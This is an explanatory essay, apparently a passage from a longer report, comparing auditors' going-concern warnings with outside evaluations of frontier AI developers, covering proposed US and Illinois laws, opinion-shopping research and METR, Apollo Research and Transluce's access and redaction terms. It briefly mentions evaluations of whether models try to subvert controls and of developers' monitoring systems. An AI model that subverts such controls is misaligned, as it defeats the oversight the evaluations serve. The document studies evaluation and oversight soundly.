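In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire licensed evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations, to check compliance and assess whether the developers manage catastrophic risks adequately.

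The evaluators would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. The Future of Privacy Forum says they might also have to file a supplemental report if unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier finding that the developer was managing its risks adequately. This duty is the closest thing in the draft to a going-concern opinion, because it requires an outsider to raise a doubt the developer may not share.

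The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office states that evaluators would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". They could lose their licences for material failures of independence, using obsolete methods or breaking the rules. The draft would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who lawfully report violations of federal AI law. An evaluator's staff might qualify as contractors, but they would be protected only if they were reporting a violation.

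In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says the largest developers would need an assessment by a licensed evaluator at least every six months. Licensed evaluators would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, with a narrow exception under federal law. OpenAI supports the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September the bill was still before House committees.

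On 16 October, Politico published a different draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. This draft would also require outside evaluations, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Because evaluators would certify themselves, they would also have no licence to lose if their work was careless.

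The draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Contracts generally cannot forbid a disclosure that the law requires, so this duty would help an evaluator defend against a claim for breach of confidentiality. But a dangerous capability is not necessarily an imminent risk, especially when the developer says its safeguards work. An evaluator who wanted to avoid a dispute could often plausibly decide that the danger was not imminent.

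Under the same draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

| Law or proposal | Outside evaluation | Who may do it | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers describe their use of third parties | No rule | Nothing from the evaluator |
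| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Competent auditors without a financial interest; no licence | A redacted report, through the developer |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Tests of models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer's own report on the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | At least every six months | Licensed evaluators | A report after each assessment |
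| Anthropic's draft | Required | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | The evaluator's report of an imminent risk, within 72 hours |

### Safe harbours and the liability gap

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In AI evaluation, people use the term for protection from developers, who might sue over a test or a warning, and for protection from victims, who might sue over a danger the evaluator missed. Protection from developers lowers the threshold for warning because it makes warning less risky for evaluators. Protection from victims has the opposite effect because it makes staying silent less risky.

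Brundage and colleagues discuss both, but their specific proposals mostly concern good-faith testing and research. An evaluator would have to work under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and avoid copying or misusing sensitive information. In return, the developer could not sue the evaluator or suspend its account. In a later dispute, the evaluator would have to show that it had met the conditions. Developers could promise much of this by contract today, without new legislation.

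The case for protecting evaluators from victims' claims is that evaluators usually have much less money than developers or insurers. Brundage and colleagues worry that an evaluator could face liability out of proportion to its fees and its share of the blame, and would sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest models. An evaluator's willingness to give warnings makes no difference for models it has declined to test.

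The same lack of money limits how much good the threat of a lawsuit can do. The Illinois act treats $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as catastrophic. An evaluator with $20 million in assets could pay for at most 2% of that, so liability would give it no financial reason to consider the rest.

Brundage and colleagues support only a carefully limited safe harbour, because a broad one could create a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the evaluator is liable for harm that the audit covered. The June federal draft would not create this gap by itself. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, so victims could still try to sue the developer.

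The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a state bill introduced in February 2026, would also protect developers from liability for critical harms, provided they did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If both this bill and the federal immunity became law, someone injured through ordinary carelessness might have nobody to sue.

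Closing the gap would compensate victims, but it would not give evaluators a reason to warn. The self-interested evaluator in the earlier example has a 50% threshold because it loses $1 million whenever it warns and $2 million whenever it misses a danger. If expected lawsuits make up half the cost of a miss, immunity from victims' lawsuits raises the threshold to 100%, even if the developer pays every victim in full.

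The threat of losing a licence could replace the threat of lawsuits. If the evaluator expects to earn $20 million from future licensed work, and a miss carries a 5% chance of losing the licence, the expected cost of a miss rises by $1 million and the threshold returns to 50%. The June draft's rule against obsolete methods is promising because an evaluator can satisfy it by improving its tests, but not by warning more often. PolicyRisk's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists only material misrepresentation and loss of independence as grounds for revoking a licence, so an honest evaluator with poor tests might keep its licence.

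### The evaluator's threshold before and after 2028

For now, American law probably makes an evaluator slightly less willing to warn. A developer with a confidentiality agreement has a straightforward claim if the evaluator discloses confidential information, even if the warning was correct. Someone harmed by a capability the evaluator missed would need a court to extend old cases about shoes and aircraft to AI models, and would then have to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. The deterrent to warning is stronger for an evaluator bound by a strict contract than for one that has negotiated the right to publish its findings. European evaluators covered by the code's promise against retaliation have less to fear from warning, but their liability for missing a capability is no clearer.

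The Illinois audits could reverse this for some findings from 2028. An auditor that concludes a developer has broken the act must say so in its report, and the developer must publish the report, apart from permitted redactions. The auditor can hardly breach its contract by writing what the law requires. Missing a violation would become riskier, because the auditor would have had access to the evidence and its lead auditor would have signed the result. Chinese auditors warned more often when they were personally liable. But the Illinois signature carries no penalty of its own, so its effect would depend on whether victims sue and whether courts let them.

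None of this would much help an evaluator who suspects a dangerous capability in a model whose developer has followed its own framework. The evaluator would still have to decide whether to go beyond assessing compliance, with no statutory duty to do so and no clear protection afterwards.

Congress could also replace the Illinois audits before they begin. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 315. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would face outside assessments at least twice as often as in Illinois, but an evaluator that missed a danger would be much less liable to the people harmed by it.

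## How the fear of losing a client changes auditors' warnings

Fear of lawsuits makes auditors more willing to issue going-concern warnings, but fear of losing the client should make them less willing. An angry client can dismiss its auditor within weeks, while a lawsuit over a bankruptcy the auditor didn't warn about may take years to arrive, if it comes at all.

A going-concern opinion rarely surprises the client's managers. They learn that a warning is likely when the auditor asks for their plans, while they still have time to find new evidence, such as a bank's promise to extend a loan. The rules intend this. Managers can also argue against the warning. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, describe these talks as very sensitive, and particularly contentious when managers think their plans make a warning unnecessary or fear that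 it will deepen the company's trouble. If the argument fails, managers can threaten to dismiss the auditor, or replace it before it signs the report. Researchers call the search for a milder auditor "opinion shopping".

### Dismissals after a warning

Chow and Rice reported in 1982 that companies tended to change auditors after an unfavourable opinion, and later studies, up to one by Chan and colleagues in 2006, found much the same. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, note that clients who receive a warning and then survive are significantly more likely to have a different auditor the next year. The warnings to these clients were false alarms, and because the clients survived, they have future fees that they can pay to another auditor instead.

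*Costs associated with going-concern-modified audit opinions* (Carey, Geiger and O'Connell, 2008) compared Australian companies that received their first going-concern warning between 1994 and 1997 with distressed companies that received a clean opinion. The warned companies changed auditors more often, and their auditors lost proportionately more fees. But this loss includes fees from clients that failed as well as clients that left, so the comparison probably overstates what a warning costs the auditor.

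Most clients keep their auditor from one year to the next. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, counted 828 dismissals among 19,273 American company-years from 1996 to 1998, or 4.3%. Even if a warning tripled that rate, 87% of warned clients would keep their auditor. The true share could be lower, because distressed companies change auditors more often than healthy ones.

In the US, the link between warnings and dismissals weakened after 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that year, moved the choice of auditor from managers to the board's audit committee. The act also brought auditors more work, so they may have worried less about losing any one client.

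Still, counting dismissals after warnings can't show how much auditors fear dismissal, because there may be no warning on file when an auditor gives in to a threat or the client leaves before the report comes out.

### When a threat to leave is believable

Matsumura and colleagues model the auditor's decision as a game. A client that expects a warning can accept it or switch to another auditor who might not give one, and the auditor considers this when choosing its opinion. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the threat of switching works.

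Suppose a going-concern warning would cost a client $3 million in more expensive credit and lost customers, and changing auditors would cost it $1 million. The client gains by switching only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of getting a clean opinion from the new auditor.

As in the earlier lawsuit example, suppose a surviving client is worth $5 million in fees and a miss costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the auditor is sure that a warning would drive the client away, a false alarm costs $5 million and the warning threshold is 83%, up from 50% when the client had only a 20% chance of leaving. If the auditor is sure the client would stay, a false alarm costs almost nothing and the threshold falls close to zero.

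How much an auditor fears losing a client depends on what other auditors would do. A strict auditor has little to fear if all its competitors are equally strict, but one lenient competitor can be enough to make it hesitate to issue a warning. The same could happen to AI evaluators if developers can choose among them.

A client's threat to leave can also influence an auditor without being carried out. Suppose an auditor warns only when the chance of failure is above 83%. If a client has a 60% chance of failing, the auditor stays silent and the client has no reason to leave. The file would later show only a clean opinion and a client that stayed.

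Timing limits a client's threat to dismiss its auditor, because dismissing the auditor after it has signed the report does not remove the warning. A client that starts looking for a new auditor too late can only punish the current one by withholding next year's fees. That may be enough to frighten the auditor, but it helps the client only if next year's auditor is more lenient.

### How Lennox tested for opinion shopping

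Early American studies tested for opinion shopping by comparing the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new auditors' opinions were generally no more favourable, so researchers concluded that shopping did not work.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, rejected comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they switch auditors. Suppose 100 companies received clean opinions last year, but their business has since collapsed. Their old auditors would warn 70 of them this year. All 100 switch, and the new auditors warn 40. Because warnings rose from zero to 40, switching would seem to have backfired, although it spared 30 companies a warning.

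The useful comparison is between the opinion a company received and the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors. Nobody can observe that second opinion, so Lennox estimated it using data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that switched. Earlier studies had left out the companies that kept their auditors, but a company can also shop for a milder opinion by keeping its auditor, if a new one would be stricter.

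The method has two stages. The first equation predicts unfavourable opinions, most of which were going-concern warnings in the American data:

score = γ₀ + γ₁ × (last year's opinion) + γ₂ × (finances) + γ₃ × (new auditor) + γ₄ × (new auditor × last year's opinion) + γ₅ × (new auditor × finances)

"New auditor" equals 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and 0 otherwise. "Finances" stands for several measures, including profit, debt, size and whether the company has defaulted. The probit, a standard statistical formula, turns the score into a probability. The last three terms allow for the possibility that new auditors react differently from established ones to the same facts, for instance by paying less attention to last year's warning.

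Lennox then calculated the probability twice for each company, once with "new auditor" set to 0 and once with it set to 1. For the 100 companies in the example, the results would be 70% and 40%. The second equation tests whether this difference helps predict which companies dismiss their auditors, after allowing for other reasons to switch, such as rapid growth. If companies are more likely to dismiss their auditors when a new auditor would probably be milder, Lennox concludes that they are shopping.

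He found this pattern among British companies between 1988 and 1994, and again in the American data. The American result is more surprising because US companies had to announce a change of auditor promptly, along with any disagreements with the old one over the previous two years. Earlier research had found that share prices fell when such disagreements became public. British companies did not even have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors.

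Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the American dismissals, or about 140 of the 828. The sample contained 1,321 unfavourable opinions, so even if each of those 140 dismissals had prevented one more, switching auditors would have eliminated only about a tenth of the unfavourable opinions that companies would otherwise have received. This calculation leaves out companies that shopped by keeping their auditor, and auditors who gave in before a client dismissed them.

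The shopping dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the others. Managers may have waited until they knew what the old auditor was going to write, or spent longer looking for a compliant replacement. A late change also leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

The method's main weakness is that it can account only for what is in the database. Suppose a company finds a rich new investor who asks it to use a different audit firm. The new auditor gives a clean opinion because the company now has money, and the old one would have done the same. If the database doesn't record the investor, this switch could be wrongly counted as opinion shopping.

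### Honest disagreement or a pliable auditor

Honest auditors can disagree about "substantial doubt", so a company that avoids a warning by switching auditors may have found one who sincerely agrees with its managers rather than one willing to compromise their judgment. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, tried to distinguish these cases by looking at what happened after the switch.

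Choi and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 30,333 American company-years from 2004 onwards, including 2,524 changes of auditor. Companies that switched to avoid a warning later had to correct their accounts more often than other companies, and more of their reported profit rested on managers' own estimates. They also paid their new auditors significantly higher fees. Choi and colleagues take these fees as a sign that the new auditors had compromised their independence, because an auditor who merely held a different view would have no reason to charge extra. But an honest auditor would also charge more for a troubled client that has just parted with its auditor, to cover the additional work and the risk of a lawsuit, so the corrected accounts are better evidence than the fees.

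The research changed somewhat before publication. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises the final version, which covers about 3,560 distressed companies over nine years. An estimated 57% of them shopped for opinions. Auditors issued going-concern warnings about 16% of the shoppers and 28% of the others.

The 57% can include companies that kept their auditor out of habit, because a company that stays counts as a shopper if the equations predict that a new auditor would have been no milder. The figure therefore doesn't mean that most managers went looking for a lenient auditor. Because the researchers used predicted opinions to sort the companies, the sorting itself probably produced some of the gap between 16% and 28%.

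Of the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. The sorting could explain part of this gap too, but the bankruptcies are harder to dismiss because the companies that got no warning did fail.

Misstated accounts were more common only among the shoppers that changed auditors; those that stayed were no more likely to correct their accounts than companies that had not shopped. The researchers suggest that a new auditor has spent money learning about the client and needs to keep the client long enough to earn that money back, while an established auditor has already recovered the cost. This would make auditors most vulnerable to pressure in their first years with a client. Audit firms that took on more of these switching clients tended to be outside the four biggest, and also did poorer work for their other clients.

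Opinion shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, after the PCAOB began its work, and then returned to its earlier level. The link between warnings and dismissals was also weaker after 2002. Together, these findings suggest that companies may have become less inclined to punish auditors for warnings while still wanting to avoid them.

Not all the evidence suggests that auditors give in to clients. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) looks at American clients that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. These clients avoided going-concern opinions, but mostly when their risk of bankruptcy was low. They tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and their later earnings figures were of higher quality than those of clients that tried to avoid the opinion this way and failed. Many of them were probably escaping a false alarm,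 and for those clients the move made the audit opinion more accurate.

Results also differ between countries. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found in *Opinion-shopping* that Spanish companies shopped successfully for favorable audit opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm. Earlier research in China had found that companies also shopped successfully by changing partners.

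*Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (2023) found that companies that changed auditors in the middle of the year-end audit were more likely than other switchers to receive a going-concern opinion from the new auditor. This doesn't establish that last-minute opinion shopping fails, because these companies were also riskier, and their old auditors might have warned even more of them. Like the early American studies, it can't show what opinions the companies would have received if they hadn't switched.

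Changing auditors can also cause a warning to be missed unintentionally. In *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox studied British companies between 1987 and 1994 and found that switching made audit reports less accurate, because the new auditors knew less about the company than their predecessors. A client that switches to get a more lenient auditor therefore also gets a less informed one, at least at first.

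### Fees and the opinion of the present auditor

Most research on whether fear of losing a client changes the current auditor's opinion uses fees. This is a separate question from shopping, in which a client looks for a different auditor. If fear matters, auditors should give going-concern warnings less often to clients that also buy their tax advice or consulting than to equally distressed clients that buy only an audit.

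Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange collect the results of earlier studies and add their own from Australia:

| Country and period | Going-concern opinions when non-audit fees are higher |
|---|---|
| US, 2000 (two studies) | No significant difference |
| US, 2001–2005 | No significant difference |
| US, 2004–2006 | Fewer |
| US companies that went bankrupt, 2002–2013 | No significant difference |
| UK (five studies) | Fewer in two, no significant difference in three |
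| Germany, distressed manufacturers | No significant difference |
| Australia, 2004–2013 | Fewer |

The best-known study that found no effect, by DeFond and colleagues (2002), used the first fees that American companies had to disclose. Blay and Geiger found fewer warnings in 2004–2006 and attributed the difference to the later period, not to their methods. *Audit Fees, Non‐Audit Fees and Auditor Going‐Concern Reporting Decisions* (Basioudis, Papakonstantinou and Geiger, 2008) is one of the two British studies that found fewer warnings. One of the three that found no effect controlled for the make-up of clients' audit committees, so the strength of the board may account for some of the disagreement.

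No study in the table found that higher non-audit fees went with more warnings, so any effect is probably negative, but it is not large or consistent enough to appear in every study.

Auditors can issue fewer warnings without becoming less accurate. In the Australian sample of 1,791 companies, higher non-audit fees were associated with both fewer false alarms and fewer misses. If auditors had only raised their threshold for issuing a warning, there would have been more misses, so the result supports the profession's old argument that auditors learn about their clients through consulting work. Companies that buy a lot of advice may also be better organised and easier to judge, which could explain the result too.

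The Australian result may help explain why the study of bankrupt American companies found no link between non-audit fees and warnings. If auditors with high non-audit fees mainly drop warnings about companies that go on to survive, that pattern cannot appear in a sample of companies that failed.

Audit fees are a poor measure of how much an auditor depends on a client. Most studies find that companies with going-concern opinions pay more for their audits, presumably because a company in trouble takes longer to audit. The Belgian auditors who warned their higher-paying clients less often are an exception.

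Auditors' dependence on a client may matter more in a recession, when lost fees are hard to replace. In 2008, as the financial crisis spread, American auditors gave fewer first-time warnings to their more important clients, at a time when investors most needed to know which companies were in danger. But this evidence covers only one year, and important clients may have needed fewer warnings because they had better access to emergency credit.

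### Rivals, former colleagues and reluctant auditors

A client's threat to leave is more believable when another firm is ready to take the work, and auditors seem to warn less when they have a close rival. *Study*, a report in The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of accountants, describes research that found more opinion shopping by clients where audit firms competed more. This is awkward for regulators who want more audit firms, because a market with many firms offers clients better prices but also more chances of finding one that won't warn.

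Personal ties can also discourage warnings, even when the auditor isn't afraid of losing the client. In a 2005 study, Lennox found that companies were more likely to receive a clean opinion if their executives had previously worked for the audit firm. An auditor may trust a former colleague's promises too readily, or find it painful to doubt them in public. But some of those clean opinions may have been deserved, because former auditors may keep better accounts and know what evidence will satisfy the firm.

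Fees and ties are only indirect signs of what an auditor is thinking. In a survey published in 1980, Thomas Kida asked auditors what they thought would happen if they gave a warning. Those who were reluctant to warn expected more harm to follow, including the loss of the client. This connects reluctance with fear more directly than any study of fees, but auditors who dislike giving warnings for some other reason could also cite the consequences as an excuse.

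The auditors in Kida's survey may have overestimated how often a warning would lead to dismissal. Lennox's low American dismissal rate suggests so, but the rate would also be low if auditors who feared dismissal usually gave their clients the opinions those clients wanted.

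## What AI evaluators can lose by warning

A developer that resents a capability warning can deny the evaluator access to its unreleased models. Nobody else can supply that access, so an evaluator that loses it has to wait until the models are released to the public. The developer often has no fees to withhold, because some of the leading evaluators take no money from it.

### Access in place of fees

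METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace.

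METR accepts free tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are like the desk an auditor borrows at a client's office, because the job requires them and they bring no profit. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, which saves it money. If an angry developer stopped providing them, METR could probably buy tokens with its donations, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer refused to share.

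Losing access could eventually cost METR donations as well. Some of the $71 million is meant for risk assessments and for evaluating developers' monitoring systems, and donors may give less if the developers stop cooperating.

An evaluator also has very few developers to work with. METR names five partners in its past risk-assessment pilots: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A big audit firm that loses one client still has many others. If one of these five developers stopped giving METR access, METR would lose its inside view of a large part of the industry, and the other four would hear about it.

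Experienced evaluators have some bargaining power because there are few of them. But a developer can hire several at once and divide the work among them, whereas a company normally has one auditor for its accounts. If a developer finds one evaluator too strict, it can give that evaluator a smaller job next time and give the interesting models to another. American listed companies have to announce a change of auditor, but a developer can shift work between evaluators without announcing it.

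### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's use of free tokens for its own engineering is slightly at odds with the condition on dependence.

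OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed in November as much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

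| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Its own reports, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
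| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work, over six weeks | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

A developer with the right to redact can weaken a warning without suppressing it, because a warning that a model is dangerous is easy to dismiss if the reasons are left out. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are meant to limit this. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

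It may be hard to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation. The best evidence that a model has a dangerous new ability may be a description of how the developer trained it or a transcript of the model using it, and the developer has legitimate reasons to keep both private.

Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI against a careless remark by one employee, but an employee who privately tells the evaluators about a problem cannot get it into the report without OpenAI's attestation or other evidence.

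Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but has agreed not to publish results about such models, a restriction that matters even more for capability warnings. Astra was still an internal model when OpenAI made its August announcement about cyber capability. Under these terms, an evaluator that had reached the same view a week earlier could not have told the public. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. That committee can act on a warning, but outsiders would not know whether it had received one.

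Under the November agreements, OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI still has to fix. But Astra went from first announcement to release in under four weeks, so even a one-month delay could mean that a warning is published after the decision it was supposed to inform.

### How an arrangement ends

A developer rarely needs to dismiss an evaluator, because the agreements are short. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. The two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably write its report on the pilot while negotiating the next agreement. Auditors seem most vulnerable to pressure at a similar stage, in their first years with a client.

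Each member of Transluce's embedded staff also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before letting outsiders see its models. If the two disagree about access, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Transluce has also promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much.

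Developers had an even easier way out of the pilot behind METR's Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each leave without public notice at any point before approving the use of their private information. All four stayed, but a fifth company could have joined, disliked METR's draft and left without readers ever knowing it took part.

METR writes that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

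Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary good editing, but METR gives the relationship as a reason. That is more worrying, because relevance is a matter of judgement and an evaluator that fears losing access may judge in the company's favour. Researchers who study auditors have to infer this kind of pressure from fees and dismissals, or from surveys such as Thomas Kida's, whereas METR disclosed it voluntarily.

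The terms have improved, though. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. In the 2026 pilot, the companies got a courtesy copy of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

### A conclusion METR accepted on different evidence

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but not the evidence Anthropic gave for it. This was the milder of METR's two main disagreements with the company.

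Besides the faults in the staff survey, METR objected to a gap in Anthropic's argument that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before that point, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported using Opus 4.6 to automate a key area of research. The lack of reports is some evidence, because customers had been using the model for months. METR's agreement therefore looks like a reasonable reading of the evidence and doesn't have to be explained by a wish to please Anthropic. However, an evaluator that wanted to criticise a developer without causing it real trouble would have written much the same review.

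METR also kept its criticism on the record. It wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, but it published both reviews and recommended that people read the original. An auditor who finds a mistake in draft accounts usually gets the client to correct it before publication, and investors never learn there was a dispute.

Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the company had not published, and METR says in its updated review that it did not assess whether omitting it was appropriate.

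METR criticises some reports more than others. In March, METR (2026) had found the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model generally clear. The difference between the two reviews is mildly reassuring, because criticism from a reviewer who always objected would be uninformative.

### A speed-up of about two

The second disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had access to, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup of more than two times seemed plausible.

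METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily think the speed-up was 1.5.

The number matters because Anthropic's AI-research threshold refers to a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the closest an outside evaluator has come to a capability warning in the cases described here. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

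On the same day, METR published a longer study of the speed-up, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

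METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Way of measuring the speed-up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
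| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons between their models misleading. The public numbers alone aren't enough to determine whether progress had doubled.

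METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement also conflict less than they first appear to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8, which is still "not yet a factor of 2". Anthropic's threshold, however, counts the whole increase as long as automation plausibly caused much of it, so a total of 2 would meet it. METR was also looking at October, when the models were newer than those in the August report. Anthropic's statement could have been true and still have led the public to underestimate how close the company was to its threshold.

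Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, was blunter than the organisation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, writing about her colleagues' study, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's milder official wording may reflect a wish to avoid conflict with Anthropic. It may also reflect honest disagreement, since Brinsa reports that most of the staff on the study, and therefore perhaps not all, accepted the estimate of about two.

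METR does not seem to have gone looking for an alarming answer, and the evidence changed its team's views considerably. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected much acceleration and that one member, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers can't examine most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could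 and could not discuss.

Anthropic's explanation is believable, because details of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its competitors, and helping them could make the race more dangerous. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

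Investors can't read an auditor's working papers either, but the PCAOB inspects American auditors' work and publishes some of its findings, so someone other than the auditor and the client checks the evidence. Nobody inspects METR's work at Anthropic in this way, and the letter to Parliament suggests that Anthropic isn't ready to let a public body do so.

Anthropic did not redact METR's embarrassing comparison of the public and private risk reports, although it had the right to remove any non-public information and could presumably have cut it. No outsider could have noticed the gap between the reports without seeing both, which is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access even when much of the evidence stays secret.

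### The dispute over METR's independence

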